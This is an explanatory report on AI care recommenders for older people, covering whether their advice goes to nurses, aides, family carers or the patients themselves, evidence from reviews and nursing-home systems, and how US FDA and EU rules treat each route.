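# Sending AI Recommendations to Care Professionals Instead of Older People: How the Arrangement Works and Whether It Makes Care Safer

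## What care recommenders are and who can receive their advice

Care recommenders are computer programs that propose an action, a priority or a plan for a particular older person, such as ending a medicine, turning a bedridden patient more often or taking a daily walk. Some apply fixed rules written by experts. Others use machine learning, deriving their advice from patterns in earlier patients' data. Care recommenders are used in hospitals, nursing homes and private homes, and who receives their advice varies. Often it goes to a nurse, doctor or aide, who then decides whether to tell the older person.

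In an invented case, a woman of 82 has taken a sleeping pill every night for years. A program reads her record, finds the pill and a recent fall, and proposes that she come off the drug, since sleeping pills can leave older people drowsy and unsteady. Doctors call this deprescribing, the planned reduction or stopping of medicines whose harm may exceed their benefit.

On the professional route, the proposal appears only on the nurse's screen. The nurse may agree and raise it with the doctor who prescribes the pill, suggest a slower reduction, or dismiss it. If she dismisses it, the woman may never learn of it. On the direct route, the proposal appears on the woman's own phone or tablet without anyone reviewing it first. She might call her doctor about it, or she might skip the pill that night. On the shared route, both the nurse and the woman see the proposal, though the woman may see it only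 after the nurse has reviewed it.

The professional route makes the nurse a human in the loop, a person who must approve, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect. Her decision not to follow the advice is called an override. An override is appropriate when the advice was wrong for this woman, for instance because the program read an old medication list and she is already halfway through a reduction that her doctor started. It is a mistake when the advice was sound and the nurse rejected it because she was in a hurry. Uptake is the share of recommendations that people carry out, and low uptake alone is not enough to tell whether the overrides were appropriate or mistaken.

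Writers on the subject usually use "human in the loop" to mean a member of staff, though the direct route also has a human in the loop, since nothing changes until the woman acts. In *Health Recommender Systems Development, Usage, and Evaluation from 2010 to 2022*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2022) see an advantage in patients using such systems without medical staff in the loop, because this reduces the workload of an overstretched health service.

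### Decision support and health recommenders

Researchers call this kind of software either clinical decision support or health recommender systems, and they do not quite agree on the boundary between the two. Clinical decision support gives a health professional patient-specific advice or warnings at the time of a decision. The idea for health recommender systems comes from online shops, which suggest products based on what they know about a customer.

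De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues (2021), in *Health Recommender Systems*, distinguish health recommenders, which advise laypersons, from clinical decision support, which advises health care professionals. Barbaric, Christofferson and colleagues (2025), in *Health recommender systems to facilitate collaborative decision-making in chronic disease management*, instead classify systems that both patients and clinicians can use as health recommenders, and value them as a way for the two to decide together. They describe decision support as part of the electronic medical record, used by clinicians at the point of care, with little role for the patient in its workflow. In their account, health recommenders can cover diet and exercise, which decision support does not, as well as therapies and medicines, provided that a person without clinical training can understand the output.

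An older definition lets either professionals or patients receive recommendations, but limits the content to general medical information. *Health Recommender Systems* (Wiesner and Pfeifer, 2014) describes an add-on to a personal health record, an electronic file that patients can open and manage themselves. The add-on may show a health professional guidelines or research articles that fit the case, or give a patient plain-language material to read without a physician's direct support. The professional can also print the plain-language version and hand it to the patient in the consultation, so that both see it. The patient's history determines only which piece of general information the system recommends. A leaflet about sleeping pills and falls therefore qualifies, but an instruction to this woman to stop this pill hardly does. The term care recommender is wider and includes such instructions.

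The boundary has also shifted because some clinical decision support now reaches patients. Such support has traditionally served clinicians at the point of care, as *New Performance Measurement Framework for Realizing Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* notes, but a newer branch is called patient-centred clinical decision support. *Real-World Performance Measurement of Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) defines it as digital technology that gives evidence-based, patient-specific guidance to patients, caregivers and clinicians. That is close to what Barbaric's team calls a health recommender. A system's label is therefore a poor guide to who receives its advice, and one has to check who uses the system.

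### How many systems address whom

Many health recommenders give their advice to lay people rather than to staff. De Croon and colleagues found 73 studies of such systems, Cai and colleagues found 63 with patients or the general public as users, and Barbaric and colleagues found 45 that advise people with a chronic disease.

These figures cannot be added together because the reviews overlap. For example, De Croon's and Barbaric's reviews both include the same trial of messages for smokers. The figures also do not show what share of all systems address lay people, because all three teams excluded systems meant only for professionals. Cai's team left out a program that helps doctors personalise prescriptions, and De Croon's left out one that sends activity recommendations to a coach instead of the person who is to be active. The counts show that sending recommendations directly to lay people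 is common in research, but not whether it is more or less common than sending them to professionals.

Barbaric's team recorded who was meant to use each system alongside the patient. Of the 45 systems, 28 were for the patient alone, 12 for the patient with a clinician, 4 for the patient with a caregiver and 1 for all three. Clinicians were therefore intended users of 13 systems (29%), even though the review looked for patient-facing tools. Designers of the systems with more than one type of user either made a separate interface for each group or added help for the non-experts.

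Most of these systems come from research projects, and the counts are dated. The latest search, Barbaric's, ended in July 2024, and only one of the 45 systems used a large language model, the type of program behind today's chatbots. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these counts about people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about their sleeping pill.

*Development and Evaluation of Health Recommender Systems* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth count, from 51 studies, on how well researchers have tested the systems on their intended users.

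| Review | Studies | Systems for professionals alone | Studies with real users in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Croon and colleagues | 73 | excluded | 39 |
| Cai and colleagues | 63 | excluded | 22 |
| Sun and colleagues | 51 | no rule against them | 17 in the abstract, 18 in the results |
| Barbaric and colleagues | 45 | excluded | 17 with trial participants, 5 with ratings or surveys (some in both groups) |

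Depending on the review, between a third and about half of the studies involved users. De Croon's figure is the highest, perhaps because that team included only studies that reported an evaluation. Most of the rest relied on offline tests, in which researchers run the program on stored data and calculate, for instance, how many of its suggestions were relevant. Such tests can show that a program picks suitable items, but not whether an older person understands the message, acts on it, or sleeps worse afterwards.

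Evidence for or against sending recommendations directly to the people they concern is limited, and even the studies with users were mostly small. Those in De Croon's review had 59 participants on average, excluding one outlier with 8,057. Only 6 of the review's 73 studies were randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to use the system or do without it. Ten studies let people use the system in daily life, and just two of those recruited patients with a diagnosed condition. Only 10 of the 63 studies in Cai's review measured anything related to health, such as blood pressure or the time it takes to fall asleep. The randomised trials in Barbaric's review all concerned motivational messages. In one, users lost more weight than the comparison group, but two studies of messages for smokers found no significant difference in actual smoking.

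### Which advice tends to go to staff

The systems for laypeople in De Croon's review recommend recipes, walks, ways to change a habit, trustworthy articles, suitable doctors and nearby hospitals. Nutrition was the largest category, with 26 studies, followed by lifestyle (24) and general health information (23). Only 9 dealt with specific health conditions, and even these were limited to suggestions such as meditation or books to read. De Croon and colleagues conclude that the systems do not intervene in the user's medical status, for example by changing medication.

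In institutions, nearly the reverse is true. *Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities*, a review of 17 studies, found that the most common purpose was medication management, the subject of 5 studies. Another 4 dealt with preventing pressure ulcers (wounds from lying or sitting too long in one position), 3 with dementia and 3 with falls, and smaller numbers with hospital admissions, malnutrition and infections. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Quality of Care in Nursing Homes*, a broader survey of 28 studies, covers risk prediction, wound diagnosis, nutrition and staffing. A nursing home resident could hardly act alone on advice about most of these subjects.

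Advice to stop a sleeping pill is thus the kind that usually goes to staff, though there are exceptions. Six of Barbaric's 45 patient-facing systems recommended drugs, including one that helps patients with diabetes and their doctors choose a medicine, and *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026) lists medication among the subjects on which patients seek personalised suggestions. The comparison is also weakened because the evidence on advice to patients comes from reviews of lay systems and the evidence on advice to staff comes from a review of tools for institutions, so each partly reflects what its reviewers set out to find.

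### Staff, family carers and older people

On the professional route, "the professional" can be a care professional, a care worker or a family carer. Care professionals, such as nurses, physicians, pharmacists and therapists, hold a licence, registration or certificate. Care workers are paid aides or assistants who wash, dress and feed people, and they often have no professional licence. Family carers are relatives or friends who do similar work, usually without pay or training. If the proposal about the sleeping pill reaches a physician, she can change the prescription. An aide who receives it can do little more than pass it on, though he may be the only one of the three who has seen how the woman walks to the bathroom at night.

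Studies are often vague about which of these people they mean. Of the 17 studies in the long-term care review, 6 did not name the intended user. Five named care home or nursing home staff, and four of those specified nurses, in one case together with nurse aides. One study named pharmacists. *Using Artificial Intelligence–Based Technologies for the Early Detection of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia*, a review of 12 studies, found nurses in 6 of them, physicians in 3 and care workers in 2. *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop*, which concerns nursing assistants, found 33 relevant empirical studies, but few treated the assistants separately from other nursing staff. This matters for any claim that "staff" catch a program's errors, because a result for registered nurses may not hold for aides.

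Family carers receive even less attention. *Artificial Intelligence Support for Informal Patient Caregivers* searched for work on AI that supports them, found 947 records and kept 10 articles. Some systems do include family carers. *Usability Evaluation of a Knowledge Graph–Based Dementia Care Intelligent Recommender System* (Leng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested a recommender for people with dementia and their caregivers. *Cocreating a Mobile Health App Providing Physical Activity Recommendations for Older People* describes a European project that gave patients and caregivers an app and professionals a web interface. Family carers complicate the three routes somewhat, because when a daughter reads the advice on her mother's behalf, no professional has reviewed it and her mother may not have seen it either.

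Designers of lay systems seldom design specifically for older people. Of the 68 articles in *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention*, 52 named no target group. Older adults were the most common target group in the rest, but only three articles named them. Despite its title, *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Recommender Systems for Promoting Healthy Habits and Active Aging* mostly covers general programs for meals, step counts and workouts. De Croon's review includes one team that installed its recommender in an older couple's flat, logged how they used it and interviewed them. Results from younger users may not apply to people with poor eyesight, several chronic diseases or a failing memory.

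Older people differ widely. Even in the dementia review, which covers a narrow field, participants ranged from mild to advanced dementia, with mean ages between 78.8 and 84 years. Three of its studies took place in acute care, six in the community and three in long-term care. The woman with the sleeping pill could be a retired pharmacist who lives with her husband, fills her own pill box and has wanted to stop for some time. She could also live alone, take ten other medicines and have nobody who would notice a bad reaction. Or she could be in a nursing home with advanced dementia, where a nurse gives her the pill each evening and she would not understand a message on a tablet. Her age and prescription are the same in all three cases, so a program that reads little else will produce the same proposal for each.

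## How advice passes through staff in working systems

Before a nurse can accept or dismiss a recommendation, a program must have correct data about the resident, produce sensible advice from them and deliver it to someone who can act on it. Someone must then check the resident, follow the advice or not, record what happened and return the result to the system. Errors can enter at every step, and the nurse can notice only some of them.

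### A nursing-home call recommender

Nursing home residents press a call button when they need help, and staff cannot always answer everyone at once. *Explaining call recommendations in nursing homes* (2022) presents a recommender engine and a mobile app that advise staff on these calls. The app shows them each call's priority, notifications and information about the resident.

Suppose that two residents of a home with such an app press their buttons in the same minute. A man who calls most nights wants his blanket straightened. A woman who hardly ever calls fell last week and now feels dizzy. The advice then passes through eight steps:

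1. The system collects data, namely the two calls and whatever the home has recorded about each resident. If nobody entered the woman's fall, her call looks no more urgent than his.
2. The engine computes a priority for each call. A rule that works on most nights can fail on the night when the man calls about chest pain.
3. The system selects a recipient, perhaps the aide nearest to the two rooms. She may be in the middle of lifting someone else, or may lack the training to judge dizziness after a fall.
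4. The app displays the advice with a reason, such as a recent fall. Without a reason, the aide has nothing to compare with her own knowledge of the two residents.
5. The aide checks the resident. Only now can anyone notice the dizziness, and an aide in a hurry may just look in from the door.
6. She acts on the advice or overrides it. Going to the man first because she heard him groan would be an appropriate override. Going to him first because his room is closer probably would not.
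7. She records the outcome. At the end of a long shift she may write that she answered the call and leave out the dizziness.
8. Her record returns to the system as feedback. If it mentions only an answered call, the engine cannot learn from it whether the ranking was right.

For the second and fourth steps, the paper cites a tool for hand-written rules and a machine-learning method called a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It also cites a program that splits a forest's prediction into the contribution of each input. An app can use this breakdown to give "recent fall" as the reason for a score if that entry raised it most. This explains how the score came about, but the score may still be wrong.

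Twelve residents and four healthcare professionals helped design the system. After four months of use, the researchers evaluated it with twelve participants. They concluded that it was a valuable tool for making decisions more accurately and efficiently, and that it encouraged staff to give feedback and add notes, which increased their confidence in it.

A study of this size can show that an app keeps working during real shifts and can reveal its more common faults. If a fault affects one user in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 users will run into it. The study is less likely to reveal rarer faults. Even if none of the 12 ran into a particular fault, it could still affect about one user in five (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is 22%), assuming the 12 resemble staff elsewhere.

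It is harder to establish whether decisions became more accurate, since one would need to know which call was in fact more urgent and how staff without the app would have ranked the two. Growing confidence is not enough evidence, because staff can become confident in a poor ranking. The paper is suitably cautious about residents' safety and claims only that the explained recommendations may contribute to it.

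### Wrong data and wrong predictions

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *KGSCS*, describe a Chinese care system that collects more than a hundred pieces of care-related information from an older person's family or caregiver. They report that older people and their families sometimes fill in the form wrongly because of age, lack of knowledge or psychological reasons, and that errors about past illnesses and medicines can be dangerous. The system therefore checks the entries against each other. For example, it shows a warning if the form lists a drug for high blood pressure but not the condition itself. This check catches contradictions, but it misses the error if the family forgets to list both the drug and the disease.

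Professional records have their own faults. *Design of a Human-in-the-Loop Centered AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Steffny, Dahlem and colleagues) describes nursing records full of free text, where homes use different terms and abbreviations for the same thing and nurses make spelling mistakes because they lack time. In *ComPASS* (Sterns, Abbott and colleagues, 2025), administrators and frontline staff said that paper and electronic records of residents' preferences were poorly updated.

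A prediction about an individual can be wrong even when the data are correct. The Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory is a 72-item questionnaire on what matters to a nursing home resident, from the type of bath to the time of getting up. Its length tires residents and delays staff. *A Machine Learning Recommender System to Tailor Preference Assessments* (Gannod, Abbott and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that shortens the interview, built from the answers of 255 residents. The program starts with 16 questions that nursing homes have to ask anyway, then recommends which of the other 56 to ask, using patterns such as "residents who care about these two things usually care about that one too". Roughly four in five of the items it recommended did matter to the resident (precision 79.2%), and it missed about a fifth of the items that mattered (recall 80.2%).

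The interviewer, typically a care worker, sees the top three recommendations followed by a ranked list and selects the questions to add. Martindale, Gannod and colleagues describe a wrong prediction in *A Comparison of Three Recommender Strategies for Facilitating Person-Centered Care*, made by a variant of the program that compares residents with each other. Three residents with similar answers said it was very important that their daily caregiver knew their needs when going to the bathroom. The program predicted the same for a fourth resident, who had rated this as not important at all.

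A wrong prediction wastes a minute if the interviewer still asks the question, but if the predicted answer goes into the care plan without the resident being asked, the resident receives care based on other people's wishes. Martindale and colleagues state that their program only selects questions and does not dictate what a resident prefers. But Gannod, who works at Tennessee Tech, says in a university news release that the software would reduce the survey to 16 questions and help identify preferences without asking the rest. The resident would then lose the chance to correct wrong predictions.

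The opposite error, in which the program wrongly treats a subject as unimportant, is harder for the interviewer and resident to notice because the question may never come up. A designer can reduce such omissions by having the program recommend more questions, but this makes the interview longer. In another of Martindale's examples, the program recommended 51 of the 56 optional questions, including all 38 that mattered to that resident and 13 that did not, so the interviewer could skip only five.

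The sample also limits who can benefit. All its residents scored at least 13 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, so the program had little data on people with severe dementia. For a later version, ComPASS-21, Sterns and colleagues describe a simpler solution in which staff reviewed the 56 optional questions themselves and picked five to add to the 16.

### When the recipient cannot prescribe

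In a nursing home, the person who first notices a problem can rarely order treatment. *Developing Mobile Clinical Decision Support for Nursing Home Staff Assessment* (Jones, Drake and colleagues, 2017) describes how this problem arose in the design of UTI Decide, a web app for suspected urinary tract infections. Many residents have bacteria in their urine without being ill. They often receive antibiotics that do not help them, partly because staff take falls, confusion or foul-smelling urine as signs of infection.

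In focus groups, nurses and prescribers in the Denver area described how a case proceeds. An aide or nurse notices a change in the resident. A nurse then assesses the resident and contacts the provider (a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant), who is usually elsewhere. The nurse and provider agree on monitoring, tests or antibiotics, and staff reassess the resident over the next 72 hours.

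In Colorado, neither aides nor licensed practical nurses may assess patients, so the designers treated them as one type of user and registered nurses as another. The registered nurse can check for fever and other symptoms and use the app to structure her phone call to the provider. The provider often decides whether to prescribe an antibiotic without seeing the resident. Providers in the focus groups said they handled most such cases by phone and that callers often had not gathered enough information. If the nurse doesn't mention that the resident has no fever, the app's correct advice may never influence the prescription.

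The team built the nurses' part first and postponed the part for providers. Four nurses or nurse managers tested the prototype on common patient scenarios. Jones and colleagues cite research that three to five testers find most usability problems. That may be true of obvious problems, but a group of four would miss a problem that affects one user in ten about two times out of three. The medical content has better support than the app, because an earlier trial of a paper version of the decision rules reduced urine testing and unnecessary treatment.

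### Accepting and rejecting care measures

ViKI pro, a system designed by Steffny and colleagues, proposes measures for the care plans of residents in German nursing homes. It covers mobility and pain, and examples from its design include adjusting pain medication and contacting a doctor after every fall. The nurse judges whether each measure is necessary and likely to work, then accepts or rejects it. Accepted measures enter the plan only when the nurse adds them. The designers chose this arrangement partly to strengthen nurses' professional identity.

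The 2023 design relied on federated learning, a machine-learning technique in which homes would train a shared model without exchanging their residents' records. A later description from the German science news service idw calls the proposals rule-based and stresses that ViKI pro makes suggestions, not decisions. Alexander Scherrer of the research institute Fraunhofer ITWM told MEDICA, a medical trade fair, that the software also explains to the nurse why certain measures are the best choice for a case. He said it replaces the manual and potentially error-prone work of finding and weighing up measures.

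That last claim is somewhat at odds with the idea that the nurse decides. A nurse reviewing a list of proposals can reject a bad one, but she is less likely to notice that a good one is missing if she no longer searches for measures herself. In the project's own tests, nurses judged 72% of the proposed measures correct, so if they had accepted every proposal, more than a quarter of the measures in the plans would have been ones they did not consider correct. Some of those were perhaps merely unnecessary, but the figure roughly indicates how much depends on the nurse's review. It does not cover measures that the system should have proposed but did not.

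Other programs also draft care plans for staff. *Application Scenarios for Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Care*, a review, describes one that uses similar earlier cases to help nurses who handle nursing home admissions. In a six-month observational study, the nurses prepared plans more efficiently. This does not show that the plans suited the residents, which is harder to measure than speed, and without a controlled comparison, the nurses might have become faster anyway.

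### Records and feedback

An override can improve later recommendations only if someone records it. UTI Decide, as first designed, worked separately from other information systems and did not archive assessments. This made it simpler to introduce, but a home could not count how often nurses had overridden the advice or see how those residents fared.

In ViKI pro's design, the nurse's assessment of each proposed measure goes back into the case database and is used to train later models. Carers also report how well the measures worked in practice, and their reports enter the database after review and approval. The nurse's assessments are less useful than these reports because they record what she expects, not what happened. If she rejects a walking exercise, nobody finds out whether it would have helped. A model trained mainly on which measures nurses accept could learn to propose what they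 already like to do.

Feedback is also patchy when people can choose whether to give it. Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2024), in *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives*, studied a program that recommends other people's recovery stories to adults with mental health problems. Two trials with 1,762 participants yielded 4,184 ratings, an average of fewer than three per person. The team made one question about each story compulsory, because voluntary ratings tend to be too favourable or too uniform. They also let users find stories without the recommender, because otherwise users mostly rate what it has already recommended, and those ratings shape its next recommendations.

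Nursing homes could copy the compulsory question, though this would take staff time. Letting staff add their own measures would, like the other ways of finding stories, give the system some information about care it had not proposed.

### Advice for family carers and patients

The professional who reviews the advice need not be the one who gives the care. In the dementia recommender that Leng and colleagues tested, a carer, often a relative, completes an online assessment of the person's walking ability, hobbies, severity of dementia and problems in daily life, behaviour and safety. The system then generates a care plan. One or two dementia experts check the plan within 24 hours and correct any inappropriate advice before the carer sees it.

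The developers chose this arrangement because China has too few dementia experts to guide every carer in real time. A delay of up to a day seems acceptable for advice on arranging a bedroom, but not for advice about someone who has just begun to wander at night. The experts also rely on their own knowledge and the carer's description. If the carer overestimates how well her mother walks, a plan with an unsuitable exercise can look reasonable to the experts, and the carer who made the error would have to catch it herself.

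After two weeks, 56 carers gave the system an average usability score of 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, where lower is better. They found the content professional and easy to understand. They also suggested adding ways for carers and professionals to interact, which the experts' behind-the-scenes review had not provided. The usability score does not measure how many errors the experts caught or whether the people with dementia were better off.

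PROCare4Life, the European project with an app for patients and carers and a web interface for professionals, sends its daily messages without such an approval step. *Cocreating a Mobile Health App Providing Physical Activity Recommendations for Older People* explains that the system sends patients with Parkinson's disease or dementia a preset notice each day for 40 days, regardless of their earlier data. At the end of a cycle, it adds routines and exercises suited to the patient's main disease. Professionals can look up past notices and patient information in the web interface, so they can discover unsuitable advice, but only after the patient has read it.

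This is probably enough for a reminder to stand up every half hour. An instruction to do a new balance exercise is riskier for someone who falls easily, and the patient's disease group alone does not show whether he does. Among 237 users, 44% agreed that the system had helped them understand the benefits of a better lifestyle, but only 33% agreed that it had helped them set personal goals. This is roughly what one would expect when everyone gets much the same messages.

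### Alerts at two American operators

Some US operators already use similar chains for urgent problems. The chief nursing officers of Trilogy Health Services and Signature HealthCARE described theirs at a conference covered by the trade publication Skilled Nursing News.

Trilogy runs more than 140 senior living communities. About 300 of its residents, chosen for their high risk of returning to hospital, wear a chest monitor day and night. If a resident's temperature stays two degrees above its usual level for about an hour, the nurse receives an alert, assesses the resident and calls the practitioner. The aim is to find infections before they lead to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction. The alert gives little information about the cause, so the nurse and the practitioner still make most of the judgements. They can dismiss a false alarm, but an infection that does not raise the temperature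 enough will not trigger this alert.

At Signature, sensors and software alert a remote "virtual sitter", rather than the nurse, when a resident moves, for example when trying to get out of bed. A sitter in Kentucky may watch eight to ten residents in Tennessee at a time. The sitter can speak to the resident through the system or phone the nurse and ask her to go to the room. A sitter who sees that the resident has only turned over can save the nurse a trip to the room, but a resident who is getting up may fall while the sitter is phoning the nurse. Relatives can also use the system and join calls with the doctor, the sitter and the resident.

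Trilogy's executive said that the device had reduced hospitalisations by 60%, and Signature's reported 80% fewer falls in the buildings with the technology, of which there were initially four. Both figures come from the operators, with no reported control group, so they call for caution. Trilogy selects residents at high risk. If it selects them shortly after a hospital stay, many would have stayed out of hospital for longer in the following months even without the device. Signature's programme added sitters to watch residents as well as software, so the sitters may account for much of the reduction in falls, even if all of it is real.

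### The systems compared

| System | Input | Recipient | What staff may change | What the older person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home call recommender | Calls and information about residents | Nursing home staff | Which call to answer first; they can add feedback and notes | The staff member who comes |
| ComPASS preference interview with recommender | Answers to 16 required questions | Interviewer, typically a care worker | Which further questions to ask | The questions, which the resident answers |
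| ViKI pro | Care records, medical history and risks | Nurse who plans the care | Accept or reject each measure | The care that follows from the plan |
| UTI Decide | Findings from the nurse's assessment | Nurse, who phones the provider | What to report; the provider decides on tests and treatment | The examination and any treatment |
| Dementia recommender | The carer's online assessment | Dementia experts, then the carer | Experts can correct the plan before release | The care that the carer gives |
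| PROCare4Life activity advice | Preset daily schedule, then disease group | Patient; professionals can look up past notices | No approval step before delivery | The notices on a phone |
| Trilogy wearable | Body temperature | Nurse, who calls the practitioner | How to respond after assessing the resident | The device and the nurse who comes |
| Signature virtual sitters | Movements in the room | Remote sitter, who can call the nurse | Whether to speak to the resident or send the nurse | The sitter's voice, the nurse, or neither |

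## What the law requires and who is liable

In the United States, the rules for a recommendation can depend on whether a nurse or a nursing home resident reads it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from that category, but only if it advises health care professionals. A company may therefore avoid regulation by showing its proposal about the sleeping pill to the nurse instead of the woman. This gives companies a reason to send recommendations to professionals even where doing so is no safer.

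### The American exemption

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a sensor.
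2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or advise a health care professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

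FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance document of 29 January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to see which products FDA intends to oversee.

The input criteria distinguish single measurements from streams of data. A blood pressure of 120/80 in a resident's record is medical information. Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that interprets a pattern remains a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

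Under FDA's definition, a health care professional is someone whom a state or similar authority has allowed to provide care by granting a licence, registration or certificate. Examples include physicians, pharmacists, registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and physical therapists. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, but it can still be sold, in some cases without a check beforehand. The agency says it supports wider access to such software, and under other policies it does not enforce the device requirements for some products, depending on their risks.

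The advice must also leave the professional a choice. A list of treatment options qualifies, even a ranked one, but a directive to give one specific treatment does not. When only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option, as long as it meets all the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary on a version of the guidance issued earlier in January, calls this a significant departure from the 2022 guidance, which required software to offer more than one recommendation.

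FDA still considers that software with a single recommendation fails the criterion, but it chooses not to act, two of its officials explained at a webinar in March (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). Cooley's statement that such software can now count as exempt is therefore imprecise. The difference matters to companies because FDA can start acting by revising the guidance, whereas removing a statutory exemption takes an act of Congress or a formal order after public comment.

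For the independent review, FDA recommends that the maker name the intended users and patients, list the data the program needs, and describe in plain language how developers built and tested the algorithm. The program should also show what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. FDA bases this on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It adds that people may fail to act because no program prompted them, and that the bias grows when a decision is urgent.

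Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single engineering paper from 2004. That citation is thin, though experiments have since found automation bias in clinicians too. A more serious weakness is that the criterion concerns what the maker intends and discloses, so a product can meet it even if the nurses who use it never open the explanation. FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to run usability tests.

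### A medication review and a sensor alert

The program in the sleeping-pill case could compare the woman's medication list and the entry about her fall with a published guideline, then show a registered nurse three options: a slow reduction in dose, drug-free treatment for insomnia, or a referral to the prescriber. The program uses recorded facts, a licensed professional receives the options, and nobody has to act within the hour. If the screen also shows the guideline, the entries used and the date of the medication list, the program would probably not be regulated as a device. FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that warn when a drug is unsuitable for a patient's condition, such as certain beta blockers for someone with asthma. It does not seem to matter that the nurse cannot prescribe, because FDA's definition depends on her licence.

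The answer is less certain if the program displays only an instruction to stop the pill. There are several reasonable ways to manage long-term use of a sleeping pill, so FDA's concession for cases with one appropriate option may not apply. FDA does extend the concession to a program that drafts a treatment plan, including medicines, for patients with cognitive impairment, if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan. A medication review might be considered similar, but a cautious company would show a list of options.

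If the company shows the woman or her daughter the same three options, with the same guideline and dates, the program becomes a device. FDA might not enforce the rules if it considered the risk low, but it is unlikely to take that view of advice about changing a prescribed medicine. The agency's list of devices it intends to oversee includes software that calculates insulin doses for patients with diabetes. The program would still be a device if the woman were a retired pharmacist who understood the guideline better than the nurse, because she would still be a patient.

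On the shared route, one product would have two functions, and FDA can treat one as a device and the other as exempt. The order of delivery may also matter. FDA treats a program as exempt if it gathers follow-up instructions to help a professional assemble a patient's discharge papers. By analogy, a summary that the nurse edits and then gives to the woman could remain exempt, while a message that the program sends to both of them at once could not.

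Software that interprets a stream of sensor data can be a device even if its alerts go to a licensed professional. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration and alerts a professional, and software that issues alerts based on glucose readings every 30 minutes. The same would presumably apply to the temperature alerts from Trilogy's chest monitor. The reasons are that such readings form a pattern, the alert is a specific output rather than a list of options, and the nurse has little time to examine its basis. The last two reasons can be enough without the first, since FDA also treats a sepsis alarm as a device even if it relies only on medical information about the patient.

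Not every repeated measurement has this effect. FDA treats as exempt a program that uses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to list follow-up options, such as an office visit or a breathing test. The situation is not urgent and the professional receives several options, but daily steps are also repeated measurements, so companies may find it hard to predict which programs are exempt. In January, FDA removed urgency from its definition of a recommendation, but this does little to help companies. Faruq and Deoras said that the agency still considers urgency when it assesses whether a professional can review the advice.

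### Care workers without a licence

FDA does not say whether aides count as professionals or caregivers. In American nursing homes, aides generally have to complete state-approved training and pass a test, and the state then adds them to a register. These certified nursing assistants arguably count as professionals under FDA's definition, although FDA does not mention them in its examples. A personal care aide in a private home often has no certificate at all, and a program that advises him probably counts as software for a caregiver. Software that advises the same aide on turning the same bedridden woman could therefore be exempt in a nursing home but count as a device in her own home.

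Even if the recommendations go to a certified aide, the software may not qualify for the exemption. In its examples, FDA expects the intended professional to have the time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. This is plausible for a registered nurse but doubtful for an aide with a few weeks of training.

A licence also does not guarantee that its holder may assess patients. FDA counts licensed practical nurses as professionals, but Colorado does not allow them to assess patients, a rule that UTI Decide had to accommodate. A company could therefore satisfy the rule on recipients by sending its advice to someone whom the state does not permit to assess the resident.

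### European rules

European law gives less weight to who reads the advice. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software with a medical purpose is a device whether its advice goes to a nurse or a patient. In a 2017 case brought by the French industry association Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice had already decided that software that checks a patient's prescriptions for contraindications, interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though doctors used it.

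Rule 11 of the regulation sorts software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess the manufacturer before sale. The software moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The rule applies to the two systems in the cases above as follows.

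| Software and recipient | United States, on FDA's interpretation | European Union, under Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication review with several options, shown to a nurse | Probably exempt | Class IIa or higher |
| The same review, shown to the resident | Device | Class IIa or higher |
| The same review, shown to an aide without a certificate | Probably a device | Class IIa or higher |
| Alert from a continuous temperature sensor, shown to a nurse | Device | Class IIa, or IIb if a change could mean immediate danger |

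A European company therefore gains less by sending recommendations to professionals instead of older people. It might still argue that a professional's review makes serious harm less likely and justifies a lower risk class, but the review does not exempt the product from the regulation.

The EU's AI Act also sets rules about the people who oversee high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment. Under Article 14, the maker must design the AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses it, such as a nursing home, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 does not require a licence, so an aide could qualify if the home trained her and let her act on her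 own judgement. A registered nurse would lack the necessary authority if her managers expected her to accept every proposal.

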